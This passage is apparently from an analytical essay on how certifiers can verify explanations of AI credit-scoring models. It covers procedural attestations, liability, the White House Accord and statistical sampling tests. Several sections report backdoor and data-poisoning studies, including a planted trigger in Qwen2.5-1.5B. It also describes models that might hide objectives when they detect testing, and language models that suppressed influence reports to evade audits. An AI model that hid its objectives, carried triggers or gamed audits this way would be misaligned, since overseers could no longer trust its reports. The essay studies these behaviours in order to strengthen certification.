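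To rule that out, the certifier could list all the explanations. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a monotonic model with $N$ inputs has at least $\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1$ explanations for a decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program still listed every explanation for all the cases they tried, up to 100 per dataset.

According to Marques-Silva, computers can also find exact explanations quickly for several families of models besides monotonic ones, including decision trees, and modern solvers can handle fairly complex ensembles, which combine many models. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) extends the definition to models that output a number, by requiring the listed inputs to keep the output within a distance $\delta$ of its original value. A lender that sets interest rates by score could choose $\delta$ as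 the largest change it considers immaterial.

For complex neural networks, though, progress has stalled. Researchers ran the first experiments on exact explanations of neural networks in 2019, and Marques-Silva's 2026 overview reports "no observable improvements since then". Some researchers have turned to explanations that hold only within a certain distance of the case being explained, and others to explanations that hold only for a sample of the model's behaviour, such as its training data. Neither kind would show whether postcode matters for applicants outside that range or sample. A lender could therefore realistically get exact explanations if it chose a model that allows them, but not if it had a large language model read the applications.

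### Two models with the same test results

The main objection to judging a model only by its measured performance is that two models can perform identically in certification and very differently afterwards. Shakhovska and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. They start with a reliable model $f$ that computes a score $s_f(x)$, and add an input $v$ that is zero for every case in the certification data. The model $f$ ignores $v$. The compromised model $f'$ is the same, except that it gives $v$ a weight $W$:

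$$s_{f'}(x) = s_f(x) + W \cdot v(x)$$

For the lender, $v$ could mark applications that arrive through a partner's website that opens only after certification. During certification, $v$ is always zero, so the two models give every applicant the same score. Every statistic from the certification tests, including accuracy and calibration (whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies), is therefore the same for both. Once the website opens, $v$ is 1 for some applicants, and $f'$ may refuse them for that reason alone.

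Any test that uses only the certification data and the models' predictions on it will flag the reliable model as often as the compromised one. In a numerical check with $W = 8$, both models had an accuracy of 0.82 during certification. After the researchers activated the extra input, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 0.41. They also prove that if the input varies slightly during certification, the test results for the two models are almost identical.

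The result proves only that such pairs of models are possible. Shakhovska and colleagues say they do not claim that deployed models typically contain such an input, but they point to realistic counterparts, such as a deliberately planted trigger or a sensor channel that becomes active only under stress.

The theorem also gives no support to the developer's own explanation. The paper uses "explanation fidelity" to mean the similarity between a model's sensitivity to its inputs and that of a trusted reference model, rather than faithfulness. A developer could describe $f'$ perfectly faithfully by reporting the weight on $v$, and the model would still be dangerous. A SHAP analysis of the certification data would not reveal the weight either. For a linear model like this one, the SHAP value of an input is its weight times its difference from the average, $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$. Since $v$ is always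 zero in that data, its SHAP value is zero for both models.

The paper concludes that detecting the difference requires information about the model's internal structure, which is an argument for giving certifiers access to the model. The construction supports a weaker conclusion, because the proof restricts the certifier to sampled data. A certifier who can choose inputs could set $v$ to 1 and see the score change without looking inside the model. The postcode substitutions proposed for the lender work the same way. Trying every input is feasible when there are 40, but not with a language model, where any phrase could be the trigger.

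The paper's experiments show how hard such a trigger can be to find. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a model to predict which Telegram posts people would forward heavily, and planted a rare cue in a growing share of the heavily forwarded training posts. As that share rose from 0 to 80%, adding the cue to other posts went from fooling the model in 28% of cases to 88%, and the model's measured accuracy improved from 0.73 to 0.89. The drift in its sensitivities from the clean reference rose from 0.10 to 0.18, so the structural measure registered the attack. But the paper's limit for withholding an explanation certificate is 0.20, so a certifier applying it would have passed even the most heavily poisoned model.

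In a similar test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the planted phrase worked in 99% of cases once it appeared in a fifth of one class's training examples. Neither the performance tests nor a feature-attribution analysis of ordinary inputs exposed it, because the phrase did not occur in those inputs. The researchers tested each level of poisoning only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

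Certifiers cannot test every input, so they may want to use explanations to help choose which ones to test. Landgrebe describes an image classifier that had learned to recognise horses from text printed on the pictures. Researchers noticed this from heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter. When the same text appeared on pictures of cars, the classifier labelled them as horses. The changed labels would be equally strong evidence if the heatmaps were unreliable, but without them the researchers might not have known what to test. A certifier could similarly give a developer's explanation no weight as evidence and still use it for ideas about what to test.

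### Properties a model could hide

The compromised credit model passes its tests because the data happen to lack a certain input. A more capable model might pass because it detects that it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu therefore think behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden objective, since a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. Better techniques for drawing out bad behaviour may catch more models, but a model that passes could still be concealing an objective. Choosing the inputs freely solves the lender's problem, but it does not help if the model can detect the test.

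Their objection does not apply to limits on bias or robustness, or to showing that a model has a certain capability. These cover most of what a lender's certifier needs to know, including whether changing an applicant's postcode changes decisions. They would revise their view of hidden objectives if, over two to three years, evaluators using only behavioural tests routinely caught such objectives before release.

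Seth and Sankarapu want to try evidence from the model's internals for claims that behavioural tests cannot support. They think that if independent parties cannot reproduce this evidence reliably enough, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to substantiate rather than accept weaker evidence for the same claims. A certifier who judges only outcomes already does this by certifying that 20,000 decisions stay the same when the postcodes are changed, without certifying the reasons for those decisions.

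## The case for certifying the procedure and the signed statement

A certifier who cannot tell whether postcode plays a part in refusals can still find out which tool the developer used to conclude that it does not, which version of the model the developer tested, and who checked the work. An officer of the company can then sign the statement and answer for it.

An explanation may be wrong because the tool is faulty, and nobody knows how often that happens. The analyst may also have used an outdated model file, chosen unsuitable settings, or tried several tools and reported the most flattering result. The analyst's mistakes leave traces in records, so a certifier can check for them. Ruling them out makes the explanation more credible, though the certifier cannot say by how much.

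### What the certifier would examine

The certifier would first check the choice of method and settings, because settings alone can give an input a score of zero. In its usual form, SHAP compares an applicant with a group that the developer chooses. If everyone in that group lives in the applicant's postcode area, swapping in their postcodes changes nothing, and postcode scores zero however the model uses it. The certifier would ask why the developer chose this group and whether it recorded the reason before seeing the results.

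Version records matter because lenders retrain their models, and an explanation of the March version may be wrong about the June version. The certifier can compare digital fingerprints to check whether the file the analysts explained is the one the lender installed. Proving which file is running, however, requires cryptographic or hardware evidence, called technical attestation.

The certifier would then repeat the analysis. LIME works from randomly generated variants of an applicant, so its scores can change from run to run. With the same settings and random seed, the scores should match the developer's, but a match confirms only that the developer reported its result accurately. With 20 different seeds, postcode's score might range from 0 to 0.12, which would show that the reported zero depended on the seed.

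The developer should also have a list of the known ways its chosen tool fails and what it did about each. For example, if single scores can hide interactions, the list should say whether anyone looked at low-income applicants separately. The certifier must know the research to judge whether the list is complete, and this is the expertise that Fresz and colleagues thought certifiers would need.

Auditors are used to assessing staff competence and internal review. They can ask the analyst to justify a setting, and check that the reviewer took no part in the analysis and had the authority to reject it. If the reviewer approved all 60 explanations she received in a year without questioning any of them, the certifier should ask how closely she read them.

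The last item, disclosure of results that pointed the other way, may matter most. Suppose postcode does affect refusals, and each combination of tool and settings has a 20% chance of missing this. A developer who tries ten combinations, and whose errors are independent, will get at least one false zero with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Real tools tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would probably be lower. But a developer who can choose among results can still find a zero far more often than one who runs a single analysis. The certifier should therefore ask for the log of every run, and preferably a plan, dated before the first run, that names the tool and settings.

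### ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers some of this. The standard requires a company to assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, ensure that staff are competent, audit itself and have management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, including ones on testing, technical documentation and data. The company writes a statement of which controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. None of the controls sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful. The lender's developer could add a procedure for explanations to the certified system, but auditors might or might not sample it.

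Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by a working group of academics, auditors and companies, identifies a related weakness in early drafts of such standards, which focused on how organisations make and carry out decisions but did not settle what those decisions should achieve, whether safety, efficiency or profit. The group thought governments should set those aims, since otherwise certifiers would not know what to look for and buyers could not compare certificates.

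ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers, including rules on auditors' competence and the time an audit should take, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Under the general standard, a certification body may not sell consultancy on management systems, and it must return for a surveillance audit at least once a year during a three-year cycle. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks the certifier. But an auditor who is competent in AI may not know how SHAP fails, so an accredited team could still miss a badly chosen comparison group.

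Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework the government launched in 2022, covers explainability. It combines technical tests with process checks, in which a company answers questions and cites documents as evidence. One process check is whether the company preferred models that can explain their decisions or are interpretable by design, and the evidence is a record of how it chose the model. AI Verify's software can also calculate how much each input contributed to an output. The framework sets no pass mark, and a company can carry out the whole assessment itself.

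Seth and Sankarapu rate AI Verify best at matching claims to evidence among the seven governance instruments they compare most closely, because it breaks broad principles into claims that outsiders can test. They add that it does not settle claims about hidden objectives or deception. For the lender, it would produce a set of scores for postcode and a documented account of why the developer chose a neural network, but no finding on whether the scores were right.

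### What liability adds to a signature

A company's records come from its own staff, who may be careless or under pressure. The case for a signature is that an officer who faces a penalty for a false statement will have someone check it.

The best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify, based on their knowledge, that each annual and quarterly report contains no materially untrue statement. They also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors about significant weaknesses. An officer who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful. Many officers in turn have their subordinates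 sign statements of their own.

Evidence on the effects is mixed. Just before the Act, the American securities regulator ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their recent reports under oath. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the stock market did not react. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) found that the share prices of the banking groups covered by the order rose. Both studies measured what investors learned from the signatures, not whether the accounts became more accurate.

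Enforcement was difficult in the first case against a chief executive. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, was tried for offences that included false certification. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified that he knew of the fraud, but the jury acquitted him on every count in 2005.

A penalty for *knowing* falsehood doesn't suit explanations well, because a developer who trusts a reputable tool and reports its zero has not lied, even if the zero is wrong. A warranty would cover this case, because the developer would promise to pay if the statement turned out to be false, whatever it believed when it signed. This is one version of the manufacturer's guarantee that Fresz and colleagues consider, and it would at least compensate the people who relied on the explanation.

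Whether a warranty also makes explanations more accurate depends on whether anyone can discover the errors. Let $L$ be what the developer must pay for a false statement, and $q$ the chance that a false statement comes to light and leads to payment. A check that costs $c$ and lowers the probability of a false statement from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is worth its cost to the developer if

$$c < qL(p_0 - p_1)$$

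If $L$ is £2 million and $q$ is 5%, the developer would spend up to £20,000 on a check that lowers the probability of error from 30% to 10%. If $q$ were 50%, it would spend up to £200,000. For a claim about why a neural network refuses people, $q$ is probably low, and there may be no check that reduces the probability of error by much. Both problems largely disappear for a claim that a named reviewer repeated an analysis on 5 March, because a missing record is easy to spot and the developer can look for it before signing. Liability therefore works better for statements about the procedure than for the explanation itself.

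Someone also has to decide who signs the statement. The lender may have bought its model from one company and the explanation tool from another. The Schwartz Reisman Institute notes that AI has no well-developed scheme of responsibilities that an auditor could use to determine which of several suppliers should support a given claim.

### The White House Accord

The largest AI companies in the United States have recently agreed to outside audits of their procedures. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document contains four layers of control for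 companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working
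- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these

The external auditor thus examines the company's controls. An auditor could conclude that a company monitors its models just as it describes without confirming any explanation of why a model behaves as it does. The Accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

In December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,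 points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because an accountant has to establish that suitable criteria exist before accepting an engagement, but these companies may hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who is qualified to carry out its assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and an assessor might have helped to design the controls under review. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria and independent quality review. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and strict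 entry rules would favour firms like hers. Another commercial auditor makes a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly on the grounds that rules stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones.

Their interest doesn't disprove the gap. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for Brookings, a research institute that does not sell audits, Wheeler (2026) also objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

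### An attestation for the credit model

The lender's developer could avoid some of these problems by stating exactly what it did and what it will answer for. Its attestation might read:

> 1. I am the developer's chief risk officer. This statement covers only version 3.1 of the credit model, whose file fingerprint is in Annex A.
> 2. On 3 March our analysts ran SHAP on 500 refused applicants, drawn at random from February's refusals. They had fixed the settings and the comparison group in writing on 24 February. Both are in Annex B.
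> 3. Postcode's SHAP score was zero, to two decimal places, for all 500.
> 4. Annex C lists every other analysis of postcode that we ran on this version. One conflicted with the SHAP result, with LIME scores for postcode above 0.05 for 14 of the 500. We do not know which tool is right about those 14.
> 5. On 5 March a reviewer who had taken no part in the analysis repeated it and obtained the same scores. Her comments and our replies are in Annex D.
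> 6. We know of no accepted method for confirming that these scores reflect how the model works. I do not state that postcode plays no part in refusals, and I make no statement about proxies for postcode.
> 7. If we learn that anything in paragraphs 1 to 5 is wrong, we will tell the certification body within ten working days.
> 8. We will compensate the lender for losses caused by any false statement in paragraphs 1 to 5, whether or not we knew that it was false.

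A certifier could check the first five paragraphs against records and a repeat run. A developer would most like to leave out paragraph 4, but the run log would expose the omission. In paragraph 8, the developer warrants only facts it can establish before signing. The drawback is that in paragraph 6 the developer gives up the sentence it originally wanted to certify. If it kept that sentence, it would be making a written representation, which auditors do not accept as sufficient evidence on its own.

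### When a sound procedure gives a false explanation

A developer can follow every step correctly and still report a false explanation. Suppose the model gives each applicant a refusal score and the lender refuses anyone above 0.5. The score depends only on whether the applicant lives in area 12 and whether the loan is secured on a home. House prices in area 12 are rising, so living there lowers the score for a secured loan, but it raises the score for an unsecured one.

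| Loan | Score in area 12 | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Secured | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Unsecured | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An applicant from area 12 who wants an unsecured loan scores 0.6 and is refused. She would score 0.4 and get the loan with any other postcode, so the refusal depends on her postcode.

Now let the analysts run SHAP with a comparison group split equally among the four kinds of applicant. SHAP considers what her postcode adds before and after it takes account of her loan type, and averages the two. Before, the average score is 0.45 for everyone and 0.35 for area 12, so her postcode contributes −0.10. After, the average is 0.50 for unsecured loans and her own score is 0.60, so it contributes +0.10:

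$$a_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.35 - 0.45) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60 - 0.50) = 0$$

Everyone this model refuses an unsecured loan is in her position. If the developer's written procedure covered these refusals, the analysts would get a score of zero every time, the reviewer would reproduce it, and the officer could honestly sign the statement. The comparison group is reasonable and the arithmetic is right, but it is a mistake to read a score of zero as "no part in the decision". A certifier would discover the mistake in one run by changing only the postcode.

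Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties cannot reproducibly check it, or if the structure of the evidence does not support the claim. The attestation passes both tests as long as it concerns what the developer did. The claim that postcode plays no part fails the second test, because good records do not show that the tool was right. Seth and Sankarapu stress that a fragile claim may still be true, but people often treat it as better supported than it is.

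### What readers take a certificate to mean

Supporters can reply that certifying the procedure does not mean certifying that the explanation is correct. This defence works only if readers understand that distinction. Since the 1970s, accounting researchers have studied a similar misunderstanding called the audit expectation gap, the difference between what users of accounts expect from auditors and what auditors deliver.

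Porter (1993), in *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*, surveyed auditors and the public in New Zealand about the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors deliver. She attributed 16% of the gap to auditors who fell short of existing standards, 50% to duties that the public could reasonably expect but the standards did not impose, and 34% to unreasonable expectations. By this scheme, an applicant who expects a certified explanation to be true is asking for something that certifiers cannot yet provide. Stricter supervision of certifiers would not meet that expectation, since they may already be doing everything the standard requires.

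In *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012) found little benefit from spelling out such limits in audit reports. In their experiment, some participants read a full audit report, including its explanation of auditors' and managers' responsibilities, while others read only the auditor's opinion. Auditors and users of accounts disagreed about auditors' responsibilities, and the explanation did not reduce that disagreement. Credit applicants are likely to know less about certification than the study's financial analysts knew about audits, so paragraph 6 of the attestation may do little to correct their misunderstandings.

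Certifiers have more control over where the certificate appears. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already forbids companies from putting a management-system mark on a product or otherwise using it to suggest that the product itself is certified. A certification body could likewise forbid the developer from advertising a "certified explanation" or printing the mark on refusal letters. It could give the full attestation to the lender and its regulator, who are better able to use it.

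Regulators can also come to expect too much of procedural certificates. Seth and Sankarapu observe that a company may satisfy a law through self-attestation or a review of its own processes without making its claims checkable. They suspect that once lawmakers accept such evidence, later laws will tend to accept it too, although they offer this as a reasonable expectation and not a proven mechanism. They cite California as an example of a retreat, where a vetoed bill would have required third parties to determine whether the most capable models were safe, and the law that replaced it relies on disclosure and incident reports. A regulator that accepts procedural certificates for credit models could limit this risk by setting an expiry date on the arrangement, so that it has to reconsider once better tests of explanations exist.

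## The case for testing explanations on a sample of decisions

A developer who states that postcode plays no part in refusals is also predicting that the model will still refuse a refused application if someone changes only the postcode. A certifier can test this by running the model, without knowing how it works inside. The test is the same whether the developer based its statement on SHAP, a study of the network's circuits or a guess.

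The certifier also doesn't have to decide which explanation is true. One developer might attribute refusals to debt and another to the ratio of debt to income, and both explanations might correctly predict what happens when an applicant's debt falls by £5,000. The certifier would certify only that the predictions came true on cases the developer did not choose. Records and signatures can't provide that evidence. In the area 12 example, a sound procedure led to a false explanation, and the test would expose the error as soon as the sample included an affected applicant.

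Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built such tests into software that writes explanations. A language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision and splits it into separate claims. It then tests the doubtful claims by editing the input and rerunning the model it is explaining. It removes or rewrites claims that fail, and leaves out untestable ones or marks them as uncertain. The researchers tried this on 41 questions about models that play a survival game. They scored each explanation by deriving five predictions from it and running the game-playing model to see whether they came true. On average 46% did, against 20% for the best existing method. Only 18% came true when the language model reflected on its draft without testing it, so reflection was clearly a poor substitute for testing. The scores depend on which predictions the evaluator chose,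 so they are better for comparing methods than for judging any one explanation.

### Turning an explanation into a prediction

Some explanations are little help in predicting a model's decisions. For example, a list of 40 SHAP scores for a refused applicant does not show what the model would decide if her postcode changed, or how it treats other applicants.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this objection precise in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They consider all the models of a certain type that would give this applicant this decision, then keep only those that would also produce this explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can treat a random sample of other applicants in fewer ways than the full set could. They prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative if the certifier knows only that the model is a decision tree of any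 depth, and that counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the certifier knows only that the model is a differentiable function. These results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help. The same methods become informative for sufficiently simple models, such as trees of limited depth.

The developer therefore has to write out the prediction. The explanation "Postcode plays no part in refusals" becomes the prediction "changing the postcode never turns a refusal into an approval". "Refusals rest on income, debt and payment history" might become "changing any of the other 37 inputs leaves a refusal in place". The certificate would rest on tests of these predictions, and the SHAP scores would only be the developer's reason for believing them.

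The prediction should also be hard for an outsider to make. Anyone would expect a lender to approve more applicants if they had no debts, so we learn little about the particular model when such a prediction is correct. Kim and colleagues warn that an explanation can score well on tests with familiar data because it reflects general knowledge of the subject.

### How many decisions to test

To test the claim about postcode, the certifier draws $n$ past decisions at random, changes only the postcode in each, reruns the model and counts the altered outcomes. Let $p$ be the share of all decisions that would change. The chance that none of the $n$ cases changes is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, the certifier needs enough cases to make this chance at most 5%:

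$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For example, if 5% of decisions depended on postcode, a sample of 59 cases would all come out unchanged only 4.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for 58 cases. For small $p$, the number of cases needed is close to $3/p$, so a bound ten times tighter takes about ten times as many cases. The confidence level means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, the test would wrongly pass the model at most one time in 20.

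A clean sample never proves that the rate is zero. If the lender decides 20,000 applications a year, almost 200 of those decisions could still depend on postcode after 299 clean cases. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take more cases than the lender has in a year, so if the model is fast, the certifier might as well test every decision. Sampling is more useful if each run is expensive, as when a language model reads the applications, or if the claim also covers future applicants who resemble past ones.

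A single altered outcome refutes the claim that postcode *never* matters. The developer could claim instead that it matters in fewer than 1% of decisions, and a certifier that tolerates one such outcome would need to test 473 cases instead of 299. The certifier must set that rule before it starts, because otherwise it could keep adding cases until the result looked acceptable.

The certifier also has to define what counts as a failure. Suppose an applicant's outcome would change in only 5 of the 499 other postcode areas. A test that tries one random replacement per applicant has a 1% chance of detecting this. Trying all 499 replacements for 299 applicants takes about 149,000 runs and supports a stronger statement about each applicant.

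### Who draws the sample, and when

The calculation assumes that every decision is equally likely to enter the sample. The certifier must therefore draw the sample, because a developer could leave out awkward cases, perhaps without meaning to. The certifier should draw it from the lender's full log of decisions and check that nothing is missing by comparing the log with another record, such as the number of refusal letters sent.

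The developer should submit its explanation and commit to a model version before the certifier draws the sample. Suppose three of 299 outcomes change and all three applicants live in area 12. The developer could then add "except in area 12" to make the explanation fit the sample perfectly, but the revised explanation would still need to be tested on a fresh sample.

Cryptography can help enforce such commitments. *ExpProof* (2025) presents a protocol that guarantees the use of the same model and explanation settings throughout, though it cannot detect a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to a database of answers and the auditor looks up entries without revealing which ones.

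The certifier's choice of which inputs to change can also create an incentive to hide what influenced an answer. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that report how much each part of an input influenced their answer, when a checker can test only some of the parts. If the checker concentrates on the parts with the highest reported influence, a model that reports zero for everything avoids testing altogether, while an honest one risks losing points because the tests are noisy. When the payoffs were made explicit, five commercial language models almost always switched between reporting influence honestly and suppressing it as the audit rule changed.

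The certifier can remedy this by setting aside part of the budget for tests chosen without regard to the report. Suppose it can change 10 of the lender's 40 inputs per application and picks two of those 10 at random from the full list. Each input then has at least a 5% chance of being tested on each application, whatever score the developer gave it. Over 299 applications, postcode would be tested about 15 times. That may be enough to discourage a developer from hiding an influence, but 15 clean results rule out only failure rates above about 18%, so an input as sensitive as postcode needs a full sample of its own.

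### Rare groups

A random sample contains few members of a small group. If 2% of the lender's applicants are over 75, a sample of 299 will include about six of them. Even if postcode affected none of those six decisions, it could still affect more than a third of all decisions about people over 75.

The certifier should therefore divide the applicants into groups, or strata, and draw a separate sample from each group that matters. Ruling out a rate of 1% in a group takes about 299 cases from that group, however small its share of applicants. If the group has fewer members, the certifier can test them all. Refusals may also need their own sample, since a sample made up mostly of approvals gives little support to a claim about refusals.

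Testing many groups increases the risk that at least one gets a clean result by luck. With 20 groups, the certifier could limit each group's chance of wrongly passing to 0.25%, which keeps the total risk at or below 5%. It would then need 597 cases per group.

### What changing one input can miss

Changing only the postcode can make an application inconsistent. For example, a farmer might be given a city-centre address but still have 200 acres and a 40-mile drive to the nearest branch. If the model's decision then changes, the cause may be the odd combination rather than the postcode. This matters if the developer's claim covers only realistic applicants. The certifier could restrict replacement postcodes to areas where similar applicants live, or look for pairs of real applicants who differ only in postcode, though such pairs will be rare with 40 inputs.

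A test that finds no effect can also be misleading. Suppose the model refuses anyone whose postcode or branch is in area 12. For an applicant who lives there and applied at the local branch, changing either one alone leaves the refusal in place. Only changing both reveals that location decided the case. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tests of one factor at a time have this weakness. The lender's 40 inputs form 780 pairs and about a trillion larger combinations, so somebody has to judge which inputs to change together. A sensible start would be to change all the inputs that directly record location.

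Less obvious proxies are harder to assess. Housing type, for example, varies between areas, but a lender may also have financial reasons to consider it. The certifier can measure how often changing the housing type alters a decision, but the result won't settle whether the model uses it as a stand-in for postcode. Settling that requires data on who lives where and how they repay, as well as a definition of an unacceptable proxy.

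### How notified bodies sample device files

Certification bodies already issue certificates after examining only a sample of the evidence. In the EU, a manufacturer of medium-risk medical devices, such as some infusion pumps, needs a certificate from a notified body that covers its quality system. The notified body does not read the technical file for every device. MDCG's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019), from a group of national regulators chaired by the European Commission, sets out how it should choose:

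- Before issuing the certificate, it assesses at least one file from each category or group of similar devices.
- Afterwards it assesses at least one file a year, and covers every category or group again before the certificate expires.
- Over the life of the certificate, at most five years, it is expected to sample 15% of the devices in each category or group.

The notified body draws up the plan and records its reasons for each choice. It prioritizes new technology and higher risk, and reviews each chosen file as thoroughly as it would review a file for the riskiest devices. If the manufacturer adds a new kind of device, the rules for initial sampling apply again. A certifier of credit models could likewise require a new sample whenever the lender retrains its model.

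Most of this would transfer well to explanations, but it does not provide a statistical bound. In a group of 40 devices, 15% is six files. Even if the notified body chose six files at random and found no faults, that result would be consistent, at the 95% level, with 14 of the 40 files being faulty. In practice, the notified body picks the files most likely to cause concern, which should find more faults but means it can't calculate a failure rate for the whole group. The system relies on expert reading and on manufacturers not knowing which file will be checked next. A certifier testing a model can run hundreds of cases with little effort, so it could combine a random sample, to put a bound on the failure rate, with a set of cases chosen because they look risky.

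The EU may soon require less sampling. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aims to reduce the burden of the device rules. The TÜV Association's *Sampling* quotes its provisions for medium-risk devices, under which notified bodies would assess the file of a representative device at the start and later files only if they had a specific concern. The association, which represents German testing and certification companies, objects that systematic assessment would no longer be possible. Its members would lose work under the reform, but they have the most experience of reading the files. The association proposes keeping the 15% rate for the first three years and then adjusting it to the manufacturer's record. The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara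 votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Explanations that cover few applicants

The claim about postcode covers everyone, so each sampled decision tests it. Local explanations are harder to check, because each one covers only applicants similar to the person who received it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data an auditor needs to check them.

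They treat a local explanation for applicant $x$ as a region $R_x$ around her and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ inside it. For example, the region might contain everyone with debts above 40% of income and two missed payments, and the rule might be "refuse". The local loss is the share of applicants in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

$$L(E, f, x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\,\right]$$

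Here $E$ is the explanation method and $\mu$ is the distribution of applicants. The auditor picks a tolerable local loss $\gamma$, such as 10%, and estimates how many applicants have explanations with a local loss of at least $\gamma$. The locality $\lambda$ is the share of applicants inside the smallest region the method produces.

In their framework, the auditor sees a random sample of applicants with the decision and explanation each received, and nothing more. It can check an explanation only against other sampled applicants who happen to fall in its region. If a region covers one applicant in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one. The amount of data needed therefore grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. More exactly, let $\epsilon$ be the larger of the two error tolerances. For any auditing method, there is some model and some explanation method for which the estimate will be wrong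 at least a third of the time if the number of applicants is at most

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed constants. In the other direction, they describe an auditing method whose estimate is accurate with any chosen probability short of certainty, given an amount of data proportional to $1/\lambda$, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not depend on $\lambda$.

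Regions shrink quickly as explanations mention more inputs. If an explanation sets 20 independent conditions and half of all applicants meet each one, its region covers about one applicant in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a geometric example in which small regions are unavoidable. The data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. If an explanation for a point on the outer sphere uses a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the region, or the region covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. This limit is one part in nine for $d = 3$ and about one part in 1.16 billion for $d = 20$.

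Together the results show that the data requirement rises in proportion to $1/\lambda$, which can rise exponentially with the number of inputs. They do not establish that an auditor needs 1.16 billion applicants for a model with 20 inputs, because the lower bound contains constants and its proof uses box-shaped regions with a constant rule rather than balls with linear rules. The results also describe worst cases. According to the paper, box-shaped explanations can be audited for data with few inputs. Its framework does not cover SHAP, which specifies neither a region nor a rule. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) derives further support for the negative result from a more general theory.

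Even if thousands of rejected applicants pooled their letters, they might be unable to tell whether the lender had invented its explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only solution is an outside auditor with more access to the model.

### When the certifier chooses the cases

The bound does not apply to a certifier that can submit its own applications. It can generate 299 applications inside a small region and run the model on each, instead of waiting for real applicants to fall there. If the rule holds for all 299, the certifier can be 95% confident that the rule fails for less than 1% of applications generated this way, however small the region is.

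The difficulty is then generating realistic applications. Local loss is measured over the applicants who actually fall in the region, and if only one in a million applicants does, the lender's records contain few examples to imitate. The certifier would know how the model treats the invented applications, but would still have to argue that real ones are similar.

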